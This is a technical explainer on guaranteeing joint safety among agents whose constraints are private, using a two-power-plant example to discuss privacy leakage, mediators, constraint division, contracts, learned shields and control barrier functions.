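# Guaranteeing joint safety when each agent's constraints are private to it

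## What does joint safety mean when each agent knows only its own limits?

Joint safety means that the combined actions of agents acting at the same time break none of their individual limits. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a company, a power plant or a piece of software. Game theorists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have all studied the problem, mostly on the assumption that every limit is common knowledge, but limits are often private. Satellite operators, for example, share orbits but keep their flight paths to themselves. Even an ordinary-looking number can reveal something sensitive. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy*, Meel and Ulukus (2025) give the example of an electric car with a maximum charge of zero, which suggests that its owner is away.

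Let a be the joint action, which consists of the actions that all agents take at the same step. Agent i has a private constraint, g_i(a) ≤ 0, and no other agent can see the function g_i. The jointly safe set contains every joint action that satisfies all the agents' constraints, so it is the intersection of the sets that each agent would accept. The slack of agent i is −g_i(a), the margin by which a satisfies the constraint. It is negative when a violates the constraint.

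Meel and Ulukus study nearly this problem. Each of their agents holds a private set of acceptable options, everybody knows the objective, and the group wants the best option that lies in every set. They assume the sets share at least one option. A real group cannot assume this, because no member can check it alone.

The constraint g_i depends on the whole joint action, so other agents can break agent i's limit even when agent i does nothing wrong. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2025) lists safety without a central authority as an open problem because "No single agent can evaluate the global constraint alone." The survey is referring to agents that see only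 part of the scene. Private constraints make the problem harder, because an agent could see every other agent's actions and still not know whether the result was safe, since it doesn't know the others' limits.

### The two-plant example

Plants A and B draw x_A and x_B units of power, each a whole number from 0 to 6, so there are 49 joint actions. Only A knows that x_A + x_B ≤ 6, perhaps because a transformer on its site feeds both plants. Only B knows that x_A + 2x_B ≤ 8, perhaps because its machines put twice as much load per unit on an old cable as A's do. Both plants know that the goal is to maximize 2x_A + 3x_B. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes a real counterpart, in which buildings control their own energy use but share the grid's capacity.

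Someone who sees both limits can easily count the safe joint actions. If B draws 0, A can draw anything from 0 to 6, which gives 7 joint actions. If B draws 1, A can draw up to 5, which gives 6 more. A has five choices if B draws 2 and three if B draws 3. If B draws 4, A can only draw 0. If B draws more than 4, it breaks its own limit whatever A does. The total is 22 safe joint actions.

The best safe joint action is (4, 2), worth 14. Adding the two limits together gives 2x_A + 3x_B ≤ 14, and the left-hand side is exactly the public goal, so no safe joint action can be worth more than 14. Reaching 14 requires using up both limits completely, which only (4, 2) does. Neither plant can make this argument alone, because each knows only its own limit.

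Suppose instead that each plant considers only its own limit and assumes the other is idle. A draws 6 and B draws 4. Each expects to stay within its limit, but together they exceed A's limit by 4 and B's by 6. Having each plant plan for both, using only the limit it knows, doesn't help either. A would then favour (0, 6) and B would favour (6, 1), and each plan breaks the other plant's limit. If each plant carries out its own half of its own plan, the outcome is (0, 1), which is safe but has almost no value.

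| Joint action (x_A, x_B) | Slack of A | Slack of B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), best safe choice | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| (6, 4), each assumes the other is idle | −4 | −6 | 24 |
| (0, 6), A's plan for both | 0 | −4 | 18 |
| (6, 1), B's plan for both | −1 | 0 | 15 |
| (0, 1), each follows its own plan | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Who has to keep a limit is a separate question from who knows it. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) revisits two classical models that differ on this question. Each player can face its own constraint in Debreu's 1952 model, while all players face the same constraints in Rosen's 1965 model. Under Debreu's model, B would have no reason to stay within A's transformer limit and could insist on (6, 1). The two-plant example follows Rosen in requiring both plants to stay within both limits, although each plant knows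 only one.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also criticise the assumption in Debreu's proof that a player always has some permitted action left, whatever the others do. In safety problems the others may leave it none. Plant A always has one here, because it can shut down and B's draw alone never exceeds 6. Had A's limit been 4, a draw of 5 by B would have broken it no matter what A did. And shutting down helps only if A sees B's draw in time, which it doesn't when both act at once.

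Joint safety is hard to achieve even when no constraints are private. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), three agents push a package around circular obstacles to a goal, under a shared constraint that the package must never touch an obstacle. The most successful method reached the goal safely in 35.6% of runs with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. Another algorithm, MACPO, failed in all three settings, although Gu and colleagues had proved that its every update respects the constraints. Their proof covers an idealised procedure that compares old and new policies at every possible state. They concede that this comparison can be intractable, so the working program has to approximate it.

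### Every step, or on average

A peak constraint must hold at every step, while an average constraint caps an expected or accumulated quantity and lets single steps exceed the cap. Suppose the two plants alternate between (6, 4) and (2, 0). Over each pair of steps they draw 4 and 2 on average, meet both limits exactly and earn 14 a step, the same as if they had stayed at (4, 2). But every other step overloads A's transformer by 4 units and B's cable by 6. This is fine if the limits are monthly energy budgets, but if the transformer trips at 7, the plants lose power at the first step.

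Many systems need both peak and average constraints. Hassan, Wadith and colleagues (2023), in *DePAint*, describe delivery drones that must obey speed and altitude limits at every critical moment of a flight, but whose energy use matters only over whole missions. Under average constraints, the best policy may have to randomise, mixing cautious and bold actions to meet the limit exactly, whereas *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) notes that under peak constraints some policy without any randomness is optimal.

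Both kinds fit into a constrained Markov game, the standard model for agents whose actions change the situation in which they act next. At step t the agents face a state s_t and choose a joint action a_t. They collect rewards and incur costs, and the next state depends only on s_t, a_t and chance. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns states into actions, possibly with some randomness. The agents look for policies that earn as much reward as possible while keeping, for every agent i,

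E[ Σ_t γ^t · c_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d_i

Here c_i is agent i's cost at one step and d_i is its limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, and E is the average over possible random outcomes. This is an average constraint. A peak constraint has no sum or average and instead caps c_i(s_t, a_t) at every step.

Versions of the game differ in whether one agent's action can directly affect another's cost, which matters when limits are private. In Gu and colleagues' version, an agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action, so other agents can do harm only by steering the group into a bad state. This fits a car that runs a red light and causes a jam in which somebody later gets hurt. It doesn't fit the two plants, where B's draw loads A's transformer at once. Hassan and colleagues let each agent's constraint depend on the full joint action and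 keep it private to that agent, so their version fits the plants better.

The formula limits only an average, so a policy can satisfy it by incurring nothing in half of all runs and twice the limit in the other half. The way researchers score violations can also hide them. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two players under one shared budget and adds up the excess over all episodes before checking whether the total is positive, so episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

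An agent that learns by trial and error keeps revising its policy, so its final policy may be safe even though earlier ones were not. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that many algorithms guarantee safety only once learning has converged. Their *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead requires every policy the learner executes to satisfy the limit, from the first episode on. To guarantee this, the learner needs a model of its environment with a known error bound, and at least one starting policy that is safe under every environment the model allows. The limit applies to an average over runs, so a single run can still exceed it. According to *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019), a learner that does not know the constraint functions will inevitably violate constraints during learning.

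A does not know B's limit, by design, but between them the plants know both limits exactly, and each can confirm that the starting point (0, 0) satisfies its own. If they break a limit on the way to (4, 2), it is because they cannot pool what they know. The choice of learning algorithm matters too. In *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024) warn that methods which enforce a shared constraint through a price satisfy it only asymptotically, and call them unsuitable for safety-critical systems.

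### Who might learn a secret

An agent may need to hide its constraints from the other agents, from a coordinator who passes messages between them, or from an eavesdropper on the line. Less obviously, it may need to hide them from an outside auditor whom the agents want to convince that their joint action is safe. The evidence that persuades the auditor may also reveal the constraints.

How these parties behave matters as much as where they sit. An honest-but-curious agent follows the protocol and infers what it can from the messages it sees. *Private Learning on Networks* (2016) notes that such an adversary wants the group to solve its problem correctly. If Plant A is merely curious, it wants to reach (4, 2) and only keeps a log of B's messages. A malicious agent may lie, tamper with messages, delete them or leave the protocol, which puts safety at risk as well as secrecy.

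Colluding agents pool what they know, but they need not be malicious in any other way. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) assumes the worst passive case, in which curious agents share information with each other and with an eavesdropper who reads all the traffic. Meel and Ulukus assume that their agents do not collude, but they point out that in ordinary methods, where agents repeatedly exchange estimates of the solution, all agents but one can combine their records and learn about the remaining agent's feasible set. With only two plants, A can learn about the other plant's feasible set from its own records.

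Encrypting messages would not fully protect private constraints, because agents can also infer them from each other's actions. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents infer each other's constraints solely from how they move, without messages. It proves that the inference converges under suitable conditions and tests the method on four-legged robots. The paper presents this as a low-overhead way for cooperating robots to warn each other, but the same inference would expose constraints that an agent wants to keep private. The joint action that agents agree on can also reveal something about the constraints behind it.

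### The trusted mediator

The simplest remedy is a mediator that every agent trusts. Each agent gives the mediator its constraint, and the mediator finds the best safe joint action and tells each agent its own part. A would hear "4", B would hear "2", and neither would see the other's limit.

Satellite operators do something close to this. The Space Data Association's *Who are the SDA* (2026) starts from the premise that "no single operator can ensure safety", so the association's members contribute their orbits and planned manoeuvres. According to its *Space Situational Awareness*, the raw data go to an independent third party, and only the members affected by a result can see it. Contracts give members legal remedies against anyone who misuses the data. The idea gained support after an Iridium and a Cosmos satellite collided. Scientific American reported that the four largest satellite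 communications providers then let one company, Analytical Graphics, combine their orbital data and alert them to danger.

So mediators can work even among rivals, but not for everyone. According to Scientific American, companies keep exact positions secret for fear of showing competitors what their satellites can do, and governments do so for fear of harming national security. Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, find that operators are still often unwilling to share the data that collision checks need, and propose running the checks on encrypted data instead. The reluctance is reasonable, because a mediator keeps everybody's secrets in one place, where one break-in or one disloyal employee can expose them all, and a lawsuit afterwards cannot make a published orbit secret again. Two hostile governments may also be unable to find a third party they both trust.

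*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a capable machine learning model could act as the third party, provided that it retains nothing between tasks and its inputs and outputs are strictly controlled. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts such a model inside a protected area of a processor, which produces tamper-resistant evidence of what the model computed. The parties must still trust the model and the people who built the chip, but no longer a company's staff.

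## How much does a safe joint action reveal about the constraints behind it?

Even a perfect mediator has to tell the plants what to do, and its instructions reveal something about their private limits. Suppose it announces (4, 2), which is worth 14, to both plants. A's transformer allows five joint actions worth more than that: (0, 6), (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Any of these would have beaten (4, 2), so A can infer that B's limit allows (4, 2) and forbids the other five, without seeing any message from B. B learns less, because its cable allows only one joint action worth more than 14, which is (6, 1). B can infer only that A's limit forbids (6, 1) and allows (4, 2).

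A mediator could reveal less by telling A only its own part, "4", but A could still rule out the same five as before. If A draws 4, its transformer leaves at most 2 for B, so the best safe joint action is worth at most 14. A doesn't yet know whether B will draw 0, 1 or 2, but it can tell from the load on its transformer as soon as the plants start up.

How much a plant learns also depends on what it knew beforehand. Suppose A knows that a unit drawn by B loads the cable twice as much as a unit drawn by A, so B's constraint must be x_A + 2x_B ≤ d for some whole number d. B accepts (4, 2), so d is at least 8, and refuses (3, 3), so d is less than 9. A therefore knows that d is 8 and has learned B's entire constraint from one announcement. B can likewise work out A's limit if it knows that the transformer's load is the sum of the two draws. The limit must be at least 6, because A accepts (4,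 2), and less than 7, because A refuses (6, 1).

### Nominal leakage

Meel and Ulukus call the information that the solution alone gives away nominal leakage. It is a floor: no method that delivers the exact solution can reveal less. For agent i they define it as

I_nom,i = I( P* ; P_1, …, P_{i−1}, P_{i+1}, …, P_N | P_i, f )

Here P_j is the set of options that agent j accepts, f is the public objective, and P* is the set of the best options that everyone accepts. I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The terms after the vertical bar are what agent i already knows. So nominal leakage measures how much agent i learns from P*, on average, about the other agents' sets, given its own set and the objective.

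P* contains every best joint action, including ties. The joint action (1, 4) is worth 14, the same as (4, 2), and A's transformer allows it. If the mediator announces all of P* and it contains only (4, 2), A learns that B refuses (1, 4) as well.

If the mediator announces just one of the best joint actions, the leakage depends on how it breaks ties. Beimel and Brafman (2018) point out in *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* that an algorithm which always returns the first solution in a known order reveals that no earlier one exists. If A knows that the mediator prefers the smaller draw for A, then A can infer from (4, 2) that B refuses (1, 4). If the mediator instead breaks ties with a coin toss, (4, 2) only makes that refusal more likely, raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3 if A had thought B equally likely to accept or refuse.

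Measuring the leakage in bits requires an assumption about A's prior beliefs. Suppose A regards B's verdict on each joint action as an independent toss of a fair coin, so that each verdict gives A one bit. The full set of best joint actions then gives A seven bits, for the six refusals and the one acceptance. But mutual information is an average over all the limits B might have had, and here it is only about 2.1 bits. Half the time B would accept (0, 6), A's favourite, and A would learn nothing more. A low average therefore doesn't protect an agent with a tight limit, because the more good options a constraint rules out, the more the answer reveals about it.

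Computing the whole jointly safe set and then picking its best member can reveal more than searching for the best member alone. In the two-plant example, A would learn whether B accepts each of the 28 joint actions that A's transformer allows, which is 28 bits instead of seven. Meel and Ulukus prove that an agent who learns the jointly safe set always learns at least as much as the nominal leakage. The two amounts are equal only if the best shared option is among the worst that the agent itself would accept, because a search for the best option alone would then also go through the agent's whole list.

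They illustrate the difference with two parties looking for the highest-rated films on both their lists. The first party's list has three films rated 4 and one rated 3. The second party's list has two of the films rated 4 and the one rated 3. The solution is the two shared films rated 4, so the first party can tell that the second lacks the third film rated 4. It doesn't learn whether the second party has the film rated 3, which the full overlap would have revealed.

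The agents must reveal more if somebody can read all their messages. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* considers agents that compute the exact maximum of their private numbers over unencrypted channels. An eavesdropper working with at least one of the agents can always tell who holds the maximum, which can't be inferred from the maximum alone. If the agents compute the median instead, the eavesdropper can tell whether each agent's number lies above or below it. A trusted mediator with secure lines would reveal neither.

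### Repeated answers and questions

Nominal leakage describes one answer to one problem, but real plants would solve a new problem every day, and what they learn adds up. Suppose that on the second day only B's output sells, so the goal is to maximize x_B and the best safe joint action is (0, 4). Suppose also that A knows B's limit is a linear inequality in which more power for either plant never reduces the load. If the mediator announces every best joint action on both days, A can work out whether B's limit allows each of the 28 joint actions that A's own transformer allows. A then knows everything about B's limit that could ever matter to it, even though the mediator revealed no more than the minimum each day.

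An agent can learn even faster by asking questions. Suppose the plants have no mediator, and A proposes joint actions that B accepts or refuses. A can find out how much B can draw while A is idle by using a binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question. A proposes (0, 3), which B accepts, then (0, 5), which B refuses, then (0, 4), which B accepts. After three questions, A knows that the limit is 4. Twenty questions would be enough to find a threshold among a million possible values.

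A can also trace the boundary of the set of joint actions B accepts. It starts at (0, 6), lowers B's draw by one after each refusal and raises its own by one after each acceptance. After twelve questions it knows B's verdict on all 49 joint actions, provided B's limit never loosens as the draws go up. Two of those questions, (5, 2) and (6, 1), concern joint actions that would overload A's own transformer. The plants could agree never to propose such actions, but B couldn't enforce the rule because it doesn't know A's limit.

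Proposals also reveal the constraints of the agent making them. Suppose A works down its list from the most valuable joint action until B accepts one. A then learns no more about B than the nominal leakage allows, but B sees which actions A proposes and can infer which ones A skipped. By the time they reach (4, 2), B knows A's verdict on all 26 joint actions worth more than 14, whereas B would have learned only about (6, 1) from the answer alone. It is easy to minimize what one agent learns but much harder to do so for both, which is why Meel and Ulukus use a protocol that also hides the questions.

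A failed search is informative too. If the mediator reports that no safe joint action exists, A learns that B refuses all 28 joint actions that A could accept, including shutting both plants down. Under the coin-toss assumption, this gives A 28 bits of information, four times as much as the answer (4, 2). An agent can also provoke failures on purpose. If A pretends to accept only (0, 4), the mediator will either return (0, 4) or report failure, so even a perfect protocol reveals whether B's limit allows (0, 4).

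### Weak and strong privacy

Researchers in multi-agent planning have worked out what privacy guarantees a group of agents can make beyond never sending the private information itself. The agents look for a sequence of actions that leads to a shared goal. Some actions and facts are public, while others are private to one agent. For example, a manufacturer may advertise that it supplies motherboards but hide its suppliers and stock levels.

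A planner is weakly private if no agent openly communicates its private facts and actions. Beimel and Brafman show that this is a weak guarantee, since it allows agents to send each other complete models of their operations with every private name replaced by a random string. A company that expects exclusivity from a supplier would then learn that the supplier has other customers, though not their names. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (Lev Lehman, Shani and Stern, 2021) gives an example with robots on Mars. If an agent announces that it will take a camera from a base, and only a rover at the base can do so, everyone knows that the agent has a rover. Plant B keeps weak privacy throughout A's twelve questions because it never sends its inequality.

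Strong privacy means that no coalition of agents can deduce anything from a run of the planner beyond what follows from its members' own information, the public part of the problem and the public part of the plan. *Secure Multi-agent Planning via Sharemind* (Bumbálek, Štolba and Komenda) defines it as the agents learning no more than if each had sent its problem to a trusted third party and received its own view of the plan. What the agents can still learn under this definition is essentially the nominal leakage, and it depends on what they choose to output. A protocol that returns every plan they all accept can be strongly private and still reveal more than one that returns a single plan.

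### The limits of strong privacy

Tožička, Štolba and Komenda (2017) prove in *The Limits of Strong Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning* that a wide class of planning algorithms cannot be strongly private, complete and efficient at once. A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. The result concerns planning models related to MA-STRIPS, in which each action has fixed preconditions and effects and each agent has its own set of actions. According to Bumbálek and colleagues, it applies to planners that search through states of the world or through partial plans, which are the most common kinds. Lev Lehman and colleagues explain that a planner is inefficient here because it has to compute every public solution to every agent's own view of the problem before returning anything.

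The conflict arises because the point at which a search stops can reveal information about the agents' constraints. Suppose each agent lists plans it could carry out itself, shortest first, and after each round the agents securely check whether their lists share a plan. Even if the check leaks nothing about plans outside the overlap, each agent learns from a failed round that every plan on its list was unacceptable to some other agent. If there are only two agents, it also knows which agent that was.

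Bumbálek and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this, both of which compare the agents' plans only once. In the one-shot version, each agent randomly selects some of its plans, and the group stops after the comparison even if it has found nothing. In the full version, each agent lists all its plans before the comparison. Both can be strongly private if the comparison is secure, but the one-shot version may miss a plan that exists, and the full version never finishes if an agent has infinitely many plans.

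The two plants could easily run the full version, in which A lists 28 joint actions, B lists 23, and a secure comparison returns only the best one they share. If each listed ten at random instead, (4, 2) would appear on both lists only about 16% of the time. The theorem becomes a real obstacle when the options are sequences of actions, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

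It also doesn't make strong privacy impossible in principle. Beimel and Brafman note that general cryptographic methods with precise guarantees have existed since the 1980s, but that even the most efficient versions are too slow for realistic planning problems. Bumbálek and colleagues built a one-shot planner with a secure comparison and found its performance competitive, but they don't claim full strong privacy because the agents share public facts in a preparatory step, which may leak private information.

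*Differentially Private Multi-Agent Planning for Logistic-like Problems* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports achieving all three properties at once for delivery problems. Its agents add random noise to what they disclose about their local maps, such as the number of bases and routes. This result doesn't contradict the theorem because it uses a different definition of "strong". The noise limits how much an observer can infer, whereas the original definition allows no inference beyond the floor.

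Another way out is to state openly what may leak and prove that nothing else does. Tožička and colleagues show that a planner can be efficient and complete if strong privacy only has to hold in a restricted sense, based on classes of equivalent problems. Beimel and Brafman develop a guarantee of this kind. They choose a leakage function β, which maps the agents' combined inputs to the information that the algorithm is allowed to reveal. The algorithm is β-indistinguishable if, for every coalition T and any two sets of inputs x and y,

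x_i = y_i for all i in T, and β(x) = β(y), together imply view_T(x) = view_T(y)

The coalition's view consists of its own inputs and all the messages. If two problems have the same β and give the coalition the same inputs, the coalition cannot tell them apart, however much computing power it has. The guarantee assumes that the agents are honest but curious, though they may collude.

Beimel and Brafman prove this for a version of Secure-MAFS, a practical planner Brafman introduced in 2015. The agents explore possible plans together and send each other the states they reach, with the private parts replaced by meaningless labels. An agent never sends two states that differ only in its own private part. Here β is the public part of the search tree, which shows which public actions can follow which, and with what public results. According to Lev Lehman and colleagues, earlier proofs of strong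 privacy for Secure-MAFS covered only a few domains, such as logistics and satellites, and only under further restrictions. The new guarantee is weaker than strong privacy but holds in every domain.

Secure-MAFS does leak some information in practice. In a small example from *Reveal or Hide* (Štolba 2017), an observer starts with 32,400 possible models of how the agents' actions work. After watching the planner run, the observer can narrow them down to 30,375, a leak of about 0.1 bits, so Secure-MAFS is not strongly private in general. Štolba also proves that it never leaks more than the original planner, MAFS, if both explore in the same order of preference.

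For private constraints, though, the permitted leakage can be exactly what the agents want to hide. The public search tree hides how an agent carries out an action but shows when it can. That suits the manufacturer, which doesn't mind others knowing that it can deliver motherboards. But if the two plants treated each draw as a public action, the tree would show every combination that B allows, and A could learn B's entire limit without the planner breaking its guarantee.

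## Can a joint constraint be divided in advance so that each agent can act alone?

The two plants leak information about their limits whenever they coordinate, so they might prefer to coordinate only once. They could agree on permitted sets of draws, S_A for A and S_B for B, such that every combination in the product set S_A × S_B is jointly safe. For example, if A never draws more than 4 and B never more than 2, the transformer carries at most 4 + 2 = 6 and the cable at most 4 + 2×2 = 8. After agreeing on these sets, neither plant needs to know what the other is drawing. B also learns nothing more about the transformer from A's draws, however long it watches, provided A chooses freely within S_A.

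The price is flexibility. This division keeps 15 of the 22 safe joint actions and gives up the other seven, such as (6, 0) and (0, 4). No other division keeps more. There are five that cannot be enlarged without becoming unsafe:

| Permitted draws | Safe joint actions kept | Highest 2x_A + 3x_B | Highest x_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A up to 6, B none | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| A up to 5, B up to 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
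| A up to 4, B up to 2 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| A up to 2, B up to 3 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| A none, B up to 4 | 5 | 12 | 4 |

The third division happens to contain (4, 2), the best joint action for the original goal. But on a day when only B's output sells, it limits B to 2, although B could safely draw 4. No division works for both days, because a product set that contains (4, 2) and (0, 4) must also contain (4, 4), which overloads both the transformer and the cable.

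The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. If n agents share one limit on their total draw and can draw any fractional amount, the largest product set covers n!/nⁿ of the jointly safe set. That is half for two agents, 22% for three and less than 4% for five.

Somebody also has to find the division, and neither plant can do so alone. A can see that caps of 3 and 3 would keep its transformer within its limit, but it can't see that they would overload B's cable. Checking a proposed division is easier. The load on each plant's equipment is highest when both plants draw their maximum, so each plant only has to test that one joint action against its own limit. The plants could therefore search by proposing caps to each other, but every acceptance or refusal would reveal something about the limit of the plant that replied.

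The resulting division also reveals some private information. If A knows that the plants chose the largest possible division, it can infer that B refuses (3, 3), since caps of 3 and 3 would have kept 16 joint actions. If A also knows how the cable's load depends on the two draws, it can again work out B's exact limit. B learns less, because its own cable allows no division with more than 15 joint actions.

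### Promises that depend on other promises

A fixed cap works if each agent fully controls the quantity it promises to limit, but agents often don't have that control. A room's temperature depends on the rooms next door, so its heater can keep the room within a promised range only if the neighbouring rooms stay within theirs. An assume-guarantee contract makes this condition explicit.

Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, define a contract for agent i as a pair of sets, Assume_i and Guarantee_i, which may change over time. Let x_i(s) be the agent's state at time s, and w_i(s) the states of the agents that physically influence it. Agent i satisfies its contract if, for every time t,

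w_i(s) ∈ Assume_i(s) for all s ≤ t implies x_i(s) ∈ Guarantee_i(s) for all s ≤ t

If several agents share a task, the guarantee also covers the states of the agents that share it.

For individual guarantees to combine into a joint one, each agent must satisfy its own contract, and its neighbours' guarantees must fall within what it assumes. This is enough if influence never runs in a circle. Some agents are then influenced by nobody, so they keep their guarantees unconditionally. This makes the assumptions of agents influenced only by these true, so they keep their guarantees too, and so on through the group.

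Circular promises can fail. Suppose plant A promises to draw at most 4 as long as plant B draws at most 2, and B promises to draw at most 2 as long as A draws at most 4. If A draws 6 and B draws 4 from the start, both exceed their limits, but neither breaks its promise because each plant's assumption about the other was never true.

Liu and colleagues close this gap with a stronger requirement. All agents must start within their guarantees, and each must keep its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption has held, until t + δ instead of t. If all the guarantees hold up to time t, they then hold until t + δ, then until t + 2δ, and so on. The margin δ must stay constant. If it could shrink from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 of a second, the argument might never get past the first second. For plants that act in steps, it would be enough for each to promise a safe draw at the next step whenever the other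 has kept its promise up to the current one.

The paper applies its method to a simulated ring of 1,000 heated rooms, where each room influences its neighbours, so the promises are circular. It assumes that the overall task has already been divided into individual tasks. Its controllers also need information about how an agent's state affects the slack of the agents that share its task, so constraints are shared within each such group, both during design and while the system runs.

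Publishing a contract reveals part of the constraint behind it. If A offers to draw at most 4 provided that B draws at most 2, B learns that the transformer can carry 6. If B believes that A has asked for no more restraint than it needs, B also learns that the transformer can't carry 7, and so knows its exact capacity. A could hide the exact capacity by asking B to draw at most 1, but the contract would then allow only 10 safe joint actions instead of 15. B still has to trust A to stay within its promised limit, unless the contract includes a proof that A's controller will do so.

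Contracts can specify less about agents' behaviour by promising results instead. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) scores each agent's own task and the group's shared safety requirement between 0 and 1, and a contract can fix these scores without fixing how the agents achieve them. In the paper's example, two vehicles carry goods to a construction site and a third provides a video feed. A carrier that meets its other requirements scores 1 if it never travels in bad weather and 1/2 if it ever does. Promising 1/2 leaves the carrier free to choose its trips, but the others learn that it is willing to travel in bad weather. The designer still needs the full specification, including every vehicle's individual task, to work out which combinations of scores are possible.

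### Shields that block unsafe actions

A contract describes what an agent should do, and a shield enforces it as the agent acts. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Others block an unsafe choice after the agent makes it and give the agent negative feedback. With either kind, the agent can use almost any learning method.

For a group, a decentralised shield is a product set that can change with the state. In every state, each agent's shield permits at least one action, and every combination of permitted actions is safe. For instance, if B's cable could carry 9 units in cold weather, the shields could change the caps from 4 and 2 to 3 and 3 in winter. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis write in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier shields could guarantee zero violations only if people supplied a model of the environment and a safety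 specification in advance. The two plants would therefore have to give both limits to whoever builds the shields.

Melcer and colleagues instead have the shields learn from violations. Each agent i has a function F_i that scores its possible actions from 0 to 1 in each state s, and its shield permits those that score above 0.5. The functions feed into a joint score for the whole joint action a:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min_i F_i(s, a_i) )

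Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0 for unsafe ones. F is never lower than the lowest individual score, so once F is close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent has given its own part a low score, and that agent's shield blocks it. The extra function D handles safe joint actions that the division rules out. With caps of 4 and 2, B's shield would block a draw of 4, but D could still correctly mark (0, 4) as safe. The method rescales each agent's scores so that its best action always scores 1, which ensures that every agent has at least one action it can take.

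The experiments used a grid world, where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding, and two kitchen layouts based on the video game *Overcooked*. Over ten trials of each, the learned shields reduced unsafe actions to zero per episode. In the grid world, agents without shields first learned to crash into each other immediately, because a crash ended the episode and each extra step slightly reduced their reward. In the kitchens, agents without shields kept colliding until late in training, while agents that received a large penalty for collisions failed to learn anything useful. Shielded agents received nearly as much reward as unshielded ones.

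Collisions fell to zero only after the shields had learned from enough of them, so the method doesn't protect agents during early training. It also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that some safe joint action always exists, which rules out many systems with momentum, such as a car already moving too fast to stop.

Nobody has to write down the constraints, but the learner needs to be told whether each joint action it tries was safe. For the two plants, this means repeatedly collecting reports from A and B on whether a joint action was safe. Anyone who has the fully trained function F can evaluate it on any joint action, including safe ones that the division rules out, and so reconstruct most of the jointly safe set.

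### Control barrier functions

The shields described so far choose from a list of actions. Robots and power systems often adjust their actions continuously. For these systems, a control barrier function does a similar job by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe region.

Let h(x) be the slack in state x, so that the system is safe while h(x) ≥ 0. Suppose the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where u is the action and F(x) is the drift that would occur without it. Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024), in *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, use the standard condition

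L_F h(x) + L_G h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which the slack changes. The first comes from the drift and the second from the action. The function α is zero at zero and increases with the slack, so the slack may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If some action always satisfies the inequality and the controller varies smoothly enough, a system that starts safe stays safe, which enforces a peak constraint. In practice, the controller usually changes the agent's intended action as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

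Suppose the two plants can change their draws continuously, at rates of u_A and u_B units per hour. The transformer's slack is 6 − x_A − x_B. If α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u_A + u_B ≤ 6 − x_A − x_B

At (3, 2), the combined draw may rise by at most 1 unit per hour, and at (4, 2) it must not rise. The cable has a similar condition, u_A + 2u_B ≤ 8 − x_A − 2x_B.

Each inequality contains both plants' actions, so the problem of dividing the constraint returns. At (3, 2), the plants could split the transformer's allowance evenly and let each draw rise by half a unit per hour, but this would waste B's half whenever B didn't need it. Mestres and colleagues make the split adjustable by giving each agent an extra variable, z, which it exchanges with its neighbours:

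u_A ≤ 1/2 − (z_A − z_B)

u_B ≤ 1/2 − (z_B − z_A)

Adding the two lines cancels the z terms and leaves u_A + u_B ≤ 1 whatever the values of z, so the transformer is safe even before the plants finish negotiating them. The plants also lose no options, because any safe pair of rates is available under some values of z. Mestres and colleagues prove that the adjustable version has the same best solution as the undivided problem. Provided a safe joint action always exists, their robots satisfy the constraints at all times and gradually approach this solution. They also ran the controller on real wheeled robots.

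Each agent must know its own part of every constraint it affects. This is no problem for robots that all know the minimum distance to keep from each other. But B would have to receive half of the transformer's remaining slack, and could work out A's limit as soon as it knew A's draw. The agents therefore share the constraints in parts during operation.

### Asking neighbours for help

Instead of dividing every constraint in advance, agents could ask for restraint only when they need it. Butler, Leung and Paré (2024), in *Collaborative Safety-Critical Formation Control with Obstacle Avoidance*, develop such a method for robots that move in formation around obstacles. Keeping formation ties the robots together, so one robot's movement can push another towards an obstacle. For each obstacle, the safety condition of robot i takes the form

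Σ_j a_ij u_j + c_i(u_i) ≥ 0

Here a_ij measures how the action of neighbour j affects robot i's safety, and c_i, the robot's safety capability, covers everything else, including the effect of robot i's own action. A negative c_i means that robot i can't stay safe without help.

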